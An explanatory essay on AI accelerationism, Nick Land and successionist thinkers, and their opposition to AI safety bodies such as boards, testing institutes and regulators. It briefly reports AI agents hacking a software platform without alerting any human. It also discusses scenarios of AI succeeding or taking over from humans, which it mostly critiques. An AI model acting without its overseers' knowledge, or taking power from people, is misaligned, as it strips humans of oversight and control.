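# AI accelerationism and its opposition to safety bodies

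## What AI accelerationists want and which bodies they oppose

AI accelerationism is the view that people should develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, and that efforts to restrain it do more harm than good. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in May 2022. A wider group of investors, executives and officials hold similar views without using the name, and some of them have shaped American policy. Accelerationists' opponents include people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, as well as a few organisations, most founded since 2022, whose job is to test or restrain AI systems.

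Three claims recur in most versions of AI accelerationism: faster AI is better, society should remove or bypass the institutions that slow it down, and the resulting disruption is worth bearing. Many people accept only the first claim. An economist, for example, might want both faster AI and a strict regulator. Accelerationists oppose safety bodies because of the second claim.

Accelerationists argue for speed mostly on humanitarian grounds. According to the British magazine Prospect, they expect AI to save lives and think that people alive now owe it to future generations to speed up the research. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 NPR guide to the factions, says they also hope for a more productive economy, higher living standards, and machines that take over dangerous or unpleasant work.

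Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos and helped found e/acc, has contributed most to the case against institutions. Under that name, he argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that officials steer society using models simple enough for a person to read, that society is far too chaotic for such models, and that information degrades on its way up to the people in charge. He also argued that a corrupt person at the top spoils everything below. He thinks many competitors trying different things will find good uses for a new technology sooner than a planner would.

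This is a serious argument about ordinary markets, where a firm that guesses badly loses its own money. It is weaker where one firm's mistake can harm everyone, because the firm then loses money only after the damage is done, if at all. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the related objection that e/acc's supporters would leave a twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system, and that they neglect the new social arrangements it might need.

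Accelerationists disliked overseers from early on. In a Twitter conversation of March 2023, preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled how he and his friends began "ripping on EAs and AI safety, and the hallmonitor complex". By "hallmonitor complex" he meant people who seek to control others' lives. "EAs" are effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Their movement first concentrated on global poverty, but many of its thinkers and donors now worry most about catastrophic risks, including advanced AI. The name "effective accelerationism" mocks "effective altruism".

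Accelerationists disagree about how much disruption people should bear. According to Texas Public Radio, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that people worry too much about mass unemployment, since earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they eliminated. He accepts the disruption partly because he expects little of it. Verdon goes much further. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so he would accept a future in which machines rather than humans carry intelligence forward.

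### One word, three meanings

The term "accelerationism" predates the AI movement. In the 1970s, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path was to go further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. Nick Land and a group at the University of Warwick took up the idea in the 1990s, and the critic Benjamin Noys popularised the label in 2010. Accelerationists in this philosophical sense think we can escape the problems of capitalism and technology only by going through them. Some later adherents were on the left and hoped to move beyond capitalism. Verdon and his friends also want acceleration, but toward more capitalism rather than beyond it.

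E/acc's borrowing of the term "accelerationism" annoyed some onlookers. When Verdon announced e/acc in May 2022, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis.

Militant accelerationism is a white-supremacist ideology whose followers commit terrorism in the hope that society will collapse. It shares only its name with the AI movement. The extremists probably picked up the name in the 2010s from far-right circles that knew Land's work.

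### The safety bodies

A safety body is any organisation with a duty to test, restrain or oversee AI. These bodies differ most in what they can force a developer to do.

A company's board has the most direct power. The founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up the company in 2015 so that researchers, not investors, would have the final say on how it deployed the technology, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. A board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, though he returned within days. Its authority covers only its own company, and it needs the cooperation of staff and investors who may want something else.

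Government institutes employ scientists to examine AI models, but they cannot forbid a release. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the American centre tests models before their public release. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the models can do. The centre had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026.

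NIST, which houses the centre, calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in government in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a description that doesn't suggest an enforcement role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has to act on the centre's findings. The centre receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and closer to a sixth according to Transformer. On either figure, the United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Transformer adds that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and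 none found by the American centre.

A regulator has legal powers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

Outside evaluators are not part of the AI companies and have no law to enforce. One of them, METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures the length of the tasks that the most capable models can finish unaided. The Associated Press notes that the big developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

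Accelerationists' most practical complaint is about competition. According to The Standard, they accuse safety campaigners of acting on behalf of companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warns that small firms cannot absorb the cost of safety rules. This is a strong objection to a regulator, since a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a firm of ten people than for one of ten thousand. It is a much weaker objection to a board, which binds only its own company, or to a government tester that mostly examines the largest developers' models.

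### What the caution is about

The case for caution starts with the fact that nobody has a method that guarantees a powerful AI system will pursue goals compatible with human ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports this as a central worry of researchers on AI alignment, the field that tries to find such a method. A misaligned system may act against its makers' wishes. In a small-scale example from 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, according to Texas Public Radio. An obedient system is also dangerous if the person giving the orders wants a cyberattack or a biological weapon, two of the scenarios in The Straits Times' *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*. Flaws that engineers build into the technology today may be hard to remove later, and extinction would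 be permanent. Haste makes each of these dangers worse because it leaves less time to notice problems. It may also be dangerous in itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI could generate and test ideas so quickly that societies end up with very appealing and very harmful ones.

Much of the dispute is about whether delaying AI would lose more lives than it saves. Suppose, hypothetically, that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year and that a safety rule delays it by one year. A million people would die because of the delay. If the rule also lowers the chance of an accident that would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of one in 8,000 would save as many lives on average as the delay loses. A smaller reduction would be enough if people not yet born are counted. Accelerationists reply that a rogue AI is less likely than that, or that a delay in one country would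 not lower the chance at all because another country would build the system anyway. Their critics answer that nobody can confidently put the risk so low. No measurement currently settles the question, so people tend to rely on how much they trust markets, governments or engineers in general.

### The factions

The argument that a rival would build AI anyway matters most to the group that NPR's reporters call the "tech right". Like effective accelerationists, its members want AI to advance quickly and play down the same safety worries, but their goal is American dominance, and they argue that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Texas Public Radio names David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, along with Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The two motives can conflict, because a nationalist has good reason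 to slow China's progress, while someone who wants AI to advance for civilisation's sake has little reason to mind where it advances.

The populist right belongs to President Trump's political coalition, as the accelerationists do, but wants nearly the opposite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson object to job losses, the political power of technology companies, and threats to children and religious values. In September 2026 Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in every domain) and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to slow development, create a national regulator and deny China all American AI technology.

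Safety advocates, or "safetyists" in the NPR guide, focus on the danger of catastrophe. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The guide distinguishes them from effective altruists by saying that the altruists generally provide the money while the safetyists do the research and campaigning. This distinction is hard to maintain, since one of the guide's own examples of an effective altruist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute for AI safety. Another camp, AI ethics, includes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among its notable members. They focus on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

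These groups overlap because they answer different questions. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* gives a simple account with three positions: boosters, doomers and realists. Boosters and doomers agree that AI as generally capable as a human may be only a few years off. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, should not be a big worry now. Realists and doomers agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. So an accelerationist can find allies against almost any opponent, but those allies may disagree with him on other issues.

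Some people who want faster AI development still accept some safety bodies. In September 2026, Brockman signed a White House accord with several other executives, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The New York Times article *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Huang under "speed up". The signatories agreed to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments and create board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Huang argues that no company should ask the government for more regulation, so he seems to object to overseers imposed by law but not to those a company appoints.

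### Who counts as an accelerationist

Nobody can count accelerationists, because the movement has no membership rolls. Its followers call it leaderless, as Studio Dirt notes. Some do identify with it publicly. Andreessen and Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that its writer looked for a reason not to call himself an e/acc and found none.

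Often, though, other people apply the label, and sometimes they are critics. The Standard calls Andreessen and Sacks accelerationists and says such people make their fortunes from the technology's success. It mentions the computer scientist Yann LeCun in the same passage because he thinks the danger is overblown, though that is different from wanting faster development. The New York Times sorted people by what they want done and put Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in the middle, although he warns, as the tech right does, that rules slowing American releases would give China the lead. The label "doomer" is no more reliable. The Standard uses it for Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into camps makes them easier to stereotype and hides positions that cut across those camps.

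People can also use these labels to explain events when they lack the facts. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without a satisfying explanation, one of the most prominent rumours cast the directors as effective altruists and their opponents in the company as effective accelerationists. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* recorded that rumour when nobody outside knew why the board had acted.

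## Nick Land and the Warwick group

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari replied to the economist Samir Amin, who had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. They suggested going further into the market instead, and borrowed the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche to describe this. Nick Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) reprints the whole passage, along with an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx supported free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

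Deleuze and Guattari wanted to go further because they thought capitalism had not yet "deterritorialised" enough. Deterritorialisation is the loosening of people, things or habits from whatever held them in place. For example, a peasant tied by custom to one lord's fields becomes a worker who can sell his labour in any town, and the fields become a plot that anyone with money can buy. The two philosophers also thought that capitalism keeps putting things back in place, so that states, nations and families return. Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, kept their idea of deterritorialisation but left out this return. When an interviewer raised the omission in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land replied that Deleuze and Guattari had "absolutely zero authority" for him.

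### The Warwick unit

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant, a philosopher who called her work cyberfeminist, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), as Vincent Lê recounts in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026). Simon O'Sullivan's *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* credits Plant with setting it up and describes Land as leading it after she left academia. The CCRU's members and associates included Mark Fisher, who became a well-known critic of neoliberalism, and the musician Kode9.

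The group thought that cybernetic systems, which regulate themselves through feedback, lay beneath genetics, markets and thermodynamics as well as computing, according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). They mixed this idea with science fiction, rave music and the occult. Although they were based in a philosophy department, they regarded government, academia and established science as a deadening weight, according to Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry over jungle music.

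The unit lost its funding, and a partly fictional text from Urbanomic, Land's publisher, dates the unit's ejection from the department to 1997. By 1998 Land had left academia after a breakdown and heavy use of amphetamines. He later moved to Shanghai. Rios (2025) notes in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* that Land now tends to distance himself from the early texts and has described them as belonging to "another life".

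### Capitalism as a machine that builds itself

Land made his central argument before the unit existed, in the essay "Machinic Desire" (1993) and in "Meltdown", a 1994 talk at Warwick. Both are in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). According to Lê's Aeon essay, Land wanted above all to attack human self-importance. Around 1988 he expected a revolt against capitalism to do this. By 1993 he thought capitalism's own technology would do it more thoroughly, because a superintelligent machine would show how limited human intelligence is.

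Land writes in images and slogans, so readers have to reconstruct his reasoning, which relies on two kinds of feedback. In negative feedback, a system corrects any change. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and halves the difference between the room's temperature and that setting every ten minutes. If the sun warms the room to 24, the temperature falls to 22, then 21, then 20.5. In positive feedback, each change causes a further change in the same direction. Suppose a firm owns machines worth 100, earns 20 percent a year on them and spends all its earnings on more machines. Its machines are worth 120 after one year, 144 after two and about 619 after ten.

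Land thinks that capitalism as a whole works like the firm. Trade pays for better technology, and better technology makes more trade possible. Conventional historians would explain the growth of capitalism through merchants, empires, laws and banks. Land accepts that these exist but increasingly treats them as surface effects of this loop between trade and technology, as Epoch explains.

He then claims that the loop behaves like an intelligence. Markets reward anyone who builds a better way to process information, so over time the loop produces machines that are better at improving machines. "Machinic Desire" contains his most famous statement of this idea, which Quotewise reproduces. He describes capitalism's past as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to build itself out of whatever its enemy, humanity, already owns. In plainer terms, every firm that automates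 a task for its own reasons adds a part to a machine that nobody designed.

Land calls whatever resists this process the "human security system". It includes states, moral traditions and the human subject, meaning our sense of ourselves as the ones who think and decide. FoAM's *nick land* quotes an essay that explains his strange prose as an attempt to find some signal from outside that system. In "Meltdown" Land writes that as markets begin to manufacture intelligence, politics "upgrades paranoia, and tries to get a grip". Plant and Land complained that propaganda against positive feedback had left cybernetics a science of stability, fortified against the future. So in Land's scheme a regulator works like a thermostat, holding society where it is.

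Finally, Land predicts that the brakes will fail. He told an audience in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The philosopher Reza Negarestani, explaining Land's view in *Drafting the Inhuman*, compares the brakes to an immune system that is bound to lose once capitalism has gathered enough momentum.

The firm in the example shows when this would be true. Suppose a regulator takes 15 a year. The firm still grows, to 105, then 111, and to about 230 after ten years, by which time the regulator hardly matters. But a regulator that takes 25 a year shrinks the firm to 95, then 89, and to nothing in the ninth year. Whether the brake fails depends on how strong it is and how early someone applies it, not on positive feedback alone. Land gives no measurement that would show whether it fails.

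Land's picture of regulation is also too simple. One of his own examples of negative feedback is the governor on a steam engine, which kept the engine at a steady speed. Factory owners wanted governors because an engine running at an uncontrolled speed was dangerous and of little use for spinning cotton. Some safety rules are likewise meant to make a technology reliable enough for people to use more of it. Others are meant to stop something, and Land's argument applies better to those.

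### Too late to decide

The 2017 essay restates the argument in calmer language. Land equates negative feedback with "territorialization" and positive feedback with deterritorialisation, which he calls the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about. He writes of the positive feedback loop that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," and calls the loop nihilistic because it grows only in order to grow.

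Land also argues that faster change keeps shortening the time institutions have to deliberate, although people assume that this time will stay the same. By the time a public debate begins, he argues, any response would take too long. He calls the result a "brake failure". This is the part of his work that is easiest to accept without the rest. Many safety advocates also fear that AI is advancing faster than governments can respond, but they conclude that someone should slow it down or prepare the institutions in advance. Land concludes that paralysis is simply how people inside the process experience acceleration.

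Five years earlier, Land had turned the argument against democracy in his long online essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012). The essay gave a name and a philosophical basis to neo-reaction, an anti-democratic movement of bloggers whose best-known member, Curtis Yarvin, wanted to turn states into corporations. According to The New Yorker's summary of the essay, Land sees modern politics as a constant transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones, through which he expects democracy to ruin itself. He and Yarvin also attack what they call "the Cathedral", a loose network of universities, media, non-profit organisations and bureaucracies. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land complains that the Cathedral obstructs "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence.

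Land gave Lê a more careful version, saying that libertarian economists had explained how a free market should work but societies had ignored them. They failed because they never dealt with politics. Ordinary property exists only with the permission of a government, which can withdraw it at any time. Land therefore admires Yarvin's idea of "sovereign property", which belongs to an owner strong enough to defend it without a higher authority. A state run as a corporation would be one example.

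The point about permission is a good one, but it doesn't favour autocracy, because a corporate state strong enough to defend its property could also shut down a data centre. Land's own remarks about China suggest as much. He told Lê that China had been "stupendously good" at stopping capitalism for centuries, and that a Chinese government without foreign rivals would probably contain it again. He traced capitalism's start to the rival city states of northern Italy, where an engineer whose idea one city rejected could sell it to another. On that account, capitalism escapes control because states compete, which they can do whether or not they hold elections.

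Land made his clearest remark about AI safety in the same conversation. Lê suggested that if capitalism is a kind of artificial intelligence, then politics is an attempt to make it friendly, and he counted communism, fascism and social democracy as such attempts. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". According to Book Summaries' *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary, Land had explored the idea in lectures in 2015. In those lectures he imagined a global security institution to protect humanity from AI, and he treated debates about AI risk partly as debates about capitalism in disguise.

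This gives accelerationists a single reason to oppose every safety body, but only if they accept that capitalism really is an AI. Someone who doesn't accept this can easily separate AI from capitalism. For example, a laboratory that checks whether a chatbot will help make a biological weapon leaves the market for chatbots in place, and most firms in that market would rather not sell such help anyway.

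### The left's version

Some of Land's readers on the left accepted much of his description of capitalism but wanted to prove his conclusion wrong. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They argued that the left should repurpose modern technology for common ends instead of smashing or fleeing it. They thought logistics networks and computers could become the starting point for a society beyond capitalism, if people planned it. They cited, among other examples, an experiment by Chile's socialist government in managing industry by computer.

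Williams explained his disagreement with Land in e-flux's *Escape Velocities* the same year. He wrote that capitalism had stopped producing the shocks Land promised, and that the best anyone could now hope for was "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia and ecological collapse. He argued that anyone who wanted a radically different society would have to build it through politics. He also complained that Land reduces real differences to a single system.

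The remark about gadgets is less convincing now. By 2025, according to The New Yorker, building AI infrastructure accounted for almost 40 percent of American economic growth. But Williams's main claim was that capitalism would not produce a different kind of society by itself, and a boom in data centres doesn't refute that.

Fisher held a similar position. Xenogothic, in *Effective Accelerationism*, quotes him as denying that accelerationists want to speed up everything in capitalism "willy-nilly" until it collapses. He wanted to speed up only what capitalism stirs up and then has to obstruct, such as desires it cannot satisfy. These are hard to tell apart from capitalist growth in general. O'Sullivan thinks left accelerationists never managed to distinguish their idea of progress from capitalist development.

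Land replies that they never could. In the 2017 essay he defines capital as whatever keeps social change accelerating, so a planned economy that accelerated anything for long would count as capital. He wins the argument only by definition. A government that built computers to a plan, without private owners or profits, would be doing something very different from a venture capitalist, even if Land called both capital. He makes a stronger point in the same essay when he observes that left accelerationism seemed to be turning back into ordinary socialism.

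Benjamin Noys, the critic who named the tendency, rejected both versions. In 2010 he used "accelerationism" for the desire to make capitalism more extreme on the principle of "the worse the better". He didn't mention Land by name at first, according to Lê, but made the connection explicit in *Malign Velocities* (2014). In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), the preface to a new edition of that book, Noys grants that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology. But he objects that they only reversed the fear, treating technology as a mythic force when a critic should ask who controls it and for what purpose.

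This objection seriously weakens Land's argument because a company, unlike a loop, can be identified and located. People decide whether to finance a data centre, connect it to the power grid or switch it off. Competition may leave them little choice, but showing this would require examining the particular people and their options, which Land seldom does.

### Whether the loop has aims, and whether anyone should help it

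A feedback loop can be powerful without being intelligent. A forest fire dries the wood around it, which makes the fire spread faster, but the fire has no plan. Calling something an intelligence with aims normally requires evidence that it can represent a goal, compare ways of reaching it and change course when something gets in the way.

Markets do better than fires on this test. Lê says in the interview that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production. Many firms try different technologies, and prices show which ones work. This is a real search for solutions, and it often finds ones no single planner would have thought of. But natural selection also searches in this way, and biologists don't need to suppose that it wants anything. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Land admires, saw the market as the sum of individual people's decisions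 and rejected the idea that it was an autonomous machine.

Lê connects Land's claim to a familiar argument in AI safety, usually called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent with almost any goal would seek things such as resources, because they are useful for so many goals. Lê thinks this comes close to Land's view that power, supposedly a means, is the real end. But Omohundro and Bostrom begin with an agent that already has a goal, so their argument can't show that capitalism is such an agent, which Land needs to show.

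It is also unclear how literally Land means the invasion from the future. In Sobchak's interview for The Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, Land said that the CCRU's stories of entities haunting human minds were not metaphors, and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. No observation could test this. Spike suggests that readers can set the claim aside and still find Land's ideas relevant to the present, which seems right. An economy can push people towards dangerous technology without any mind behind it, and it might even be harder to negotiate with because it has no mind.

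Predicting something does not imply approving of it, just as a doctor who predicts that a patient will die is not recommending it. Land often claims that he neither approves nor disapproves. He agreed with Lê that asking whether one is for or against the process misses the point, and he told Sobchak that optimism and pessimism are "emotional categories" that don't apply. He also told her that the acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached".

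Elsewhere, though, Land takes sides. He said he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, and he judged a world dominated by China to be a bad outcome for capital's escape. He advised Sobchak's readers to cooperate with the process because nobody can command it. This advice follows only if resistance is hopeless, and he has admitted that it may not be. China held capitalism back for a very long time, and for years Land feared that Western governments were containing it again. He calls this mood "neoreactionary despair" and now thinks it was a bit overstated, partly because large language models arrived.

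Lê tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that capitalism is a track nobody can leave, while politics controls the speed. Land accepted this and compared it to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything but people must still choose how to act. He acknowledged that Calvinists never resolved this difficulty. On Lê's account, if politics can slow the process by fifty years, a safety body can matter enormously to everyone alive during those years, even if the outcome never changes. If that outcome is human extinction, as Land has often suggested, most people would want the delay.

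### Land and effective accelerationism

The founders of e/acc borrowed from Land, and Marc Andreessen names him among the "patron saints" of his thinking. Land doesn't discuss e/acc by name with Sobchak or in the second part of his conversation with Lê, but his recent remarks show that he sympathizes with its supporters and also differs greatly from them. In early 2026 he visited San Francisco, met people from the technology industry, and spoke at a party hosted by the founder of the AI company Midjourney. The New Yorker's reporter found him thrilled by what he had seen. He called it "holy, holy, holy capitalism" and welcomed nonhuman intelligence breaking out of democratic control.

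Scholars and critics disagree about how close e/acc is to Land. Breland (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, traces e/acc to Land but notes that its supporters keep their distance from him. Noys also sees a line of descent. He thinks e/acc shows how persistent right-wing accelerationism is, and that e/acc's followers have turned a dystopian idea from science fiction, the corporation as a living being, into a promise.

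Lê sees a misunderstanding, because effective accelerationists believe that technology and markets will solve human problems and that machines work for us, whereas Land began with what Lê calls an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Mattie Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic and still identifies as an accelerationist, objects from the left that e/acc is ordinary market optimism under a new name, with the revolutionary element removed. The start-up investor Garry Tan would accept part of that description, since he has replied to critics that technological optimism is at the core of e/acc and that its supporters want as much human abundance as possible.

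Noys is right about the machinery, since Land and the effective accelerationists both describe technology and capitalism as one self-reinforcing process and regard the institutions that restrain it as obstacles. Lê is right about the goals, since the two sides disagree about whom the process serves. Their shared description supports Land's side of that disagreement. If nobody steers the process, its growth gives humans no assurance of abundance. If customers, voters and courts do steer it, some of the restraints that effective accelerationists want to remove may be part of the reason technology has served people as well as it has.

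The difference came up at the party in San Francisco, where employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who gathered around Land at a fire pit. The musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that the second outcome was more beautiful.

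## Writers who welcome the replacement of humans by machines

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. Land usually declines to say whether he approves of this, but several engineers and computer scientists have openly approved of it. The first of them published his case five years before Land wrote "Machinic Desire". They argued from evolution and robotics rather than from a theory of capitalism.

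### From "mind children" to the speciesism quarrel

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the friendliest account of machines replacing humans in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture changes far faster. Culture has so far needed human brains to carry it, but Moravec argued that it can continue without us once machines can maintain and improve themselves. He called these machines the children of our minds and expected them to outgrow us as children outgrow their parents.

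Moravec also tried to predict when the change would come. He estimated how much computing the retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but nobody yet knew how to make them think like people.

Moravec proposed that humans could join the machines by copying their brains into computers. The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war instead. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided people into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but thought the Terrans had good reason to be afraid. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful, and he expected billions of deaths. The war is speculation, but de Garis recognized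 that many people would refuse to be succeeded by machines, a problem Moravec mostly passed over.

Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued with Elon Musk about the replacement of humans by machines at one of Musk's birthday parties. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark and Musk are also the main sources for the best-known part of the story, that Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, and The New York Times to 2015. None of these accounts comes from Page, and Musk later competed with Google in AI, so they are better evidence that the two men quarrelled than of exactly what Page believes.

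The charge of speciesism is worth taking seriously. If a digital mind could suffer and enjoy things as we do, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should make its suffering matter less. But this is a reason to treat such a mind well, not to give it control, just as someone can believe that foreigners matter as much as his compatriots without wanting a foreign army to take over.

### The proactionary principle

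The Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of futurists around the philosopher Max More, wanted technology to improve and prolong human lives, not to replace humans. Their contribution to the dispute over safety bodies was a rule for deciding when to restrain a technology, which More published in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle.

Under the precautionary principle, people should restrain a possibly dangerous activity until someone shows that it is safe enough. An influential version, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. More's proactionary principle instead leaves innovators free unless whoever wants to restrict them can justify the restriction. More also insisted that people count the benefits they would lose through a restriction as fully as the harms it would prevent.

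Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, and testing it properly takes a year. There is a 1 percent chance that a hidden flaw in it would kill 10,000 people. A strict follower of the precautionary principle would wait. A follower of More's principle would compare the 1,000 lives lost to the delay with an average of 100 deaths from the flaw, and would probably go ahead while watching for trouble. If the flaw could kill ten million people, though, the average would be 100,000 deaths, and both should wait.

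More's principle doesn't rule out safety bodies. He asked for measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, and a large enough harm would justify strict ones. But the principle favors developers when nobody can estimate the probability, as is usually the case with advanced AI, because the critic then can't meet the burden of proof.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton has made the most careful case that AI will succeed humanity. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error with rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

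Sutton developed the argument in a July 2023 talk on "AI succession", and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he reduced it to four premises:

1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can impose a single plan on everyone.
2. Researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

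He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. The second possibility makes the conclusion milder than it sounds, because augmented humans might regard themselves as the same species with better tools.

Although no single authority governs humanity, countries signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach because its developers expect to gain so much from it. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on the claim, shared by the start-up Mechanize, that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long.

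He may not need the premise about understanding, since companies already train capable systems that they can't fully explain. This makes succession likely to come sooner but harder to welcome, because people would be giving up power to something whose aims they couldn't check.

The third premise depends on what people choose as well as on what they can build. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI's leaders still want to build smarter AI, and nobody has agreed on such limits. But Altman, who heads a leading developer, would hardly propose them if he thought it was settled that no one would ever stop.

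As for the fourth premise, humans do dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans seldom govern the rest. Power also comes from law, property, weapons and numbers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a more convincing route to power in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he wrote in his own name. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than any rival's human staff, even when those staff use AI. Human managers would only slow this company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to hand over control. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of commerce although nobody had decided that they should.

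Ball's route doesn't require AI to want power, but it does require governments to keep allowing companies to operate without human managers. A legislature could forbid this, but a ban would make companies slower, and countries without one would gain an advantage over those that had one.

Even if each of the four premises is plausible, they don't make succession inevitable. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent.

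### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

The four premises don't include the claim that succession would be good. Musk predicts that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence and regards this as a danger. Ball told an audience at Harvard that much of the AI industry accepts a future run by machines, but he didn't think this was because people liked it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

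Sutton also says that we should not resist. One of his reasons, which Landymore takes from an interview in The Wall Street Journal, is that there is nothing sacred about humans and that most species go extinct. The claim about extinction is true, but it doesn't support his conclusion, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make it acceptable to kill someone.

Sutton also compares building AI to having a child, and asks whether a parent would want a button to switch the child off for misbehaving. Parents may not want such a button, but they often restrain young children, and grown children live under the same laws as everyone else. Parents also don't normally expect one child to take power from all the others.

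Sutton's better reason is that an AI that replaced everyone might carry on civilisation, while an asteroid that killed everyone would end it. He told Jacobin that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Someone who thinks that all minds count equally should therefore consider extinction by AI less bad than extinction by asteroid, provided the AI has the right sort of mind.

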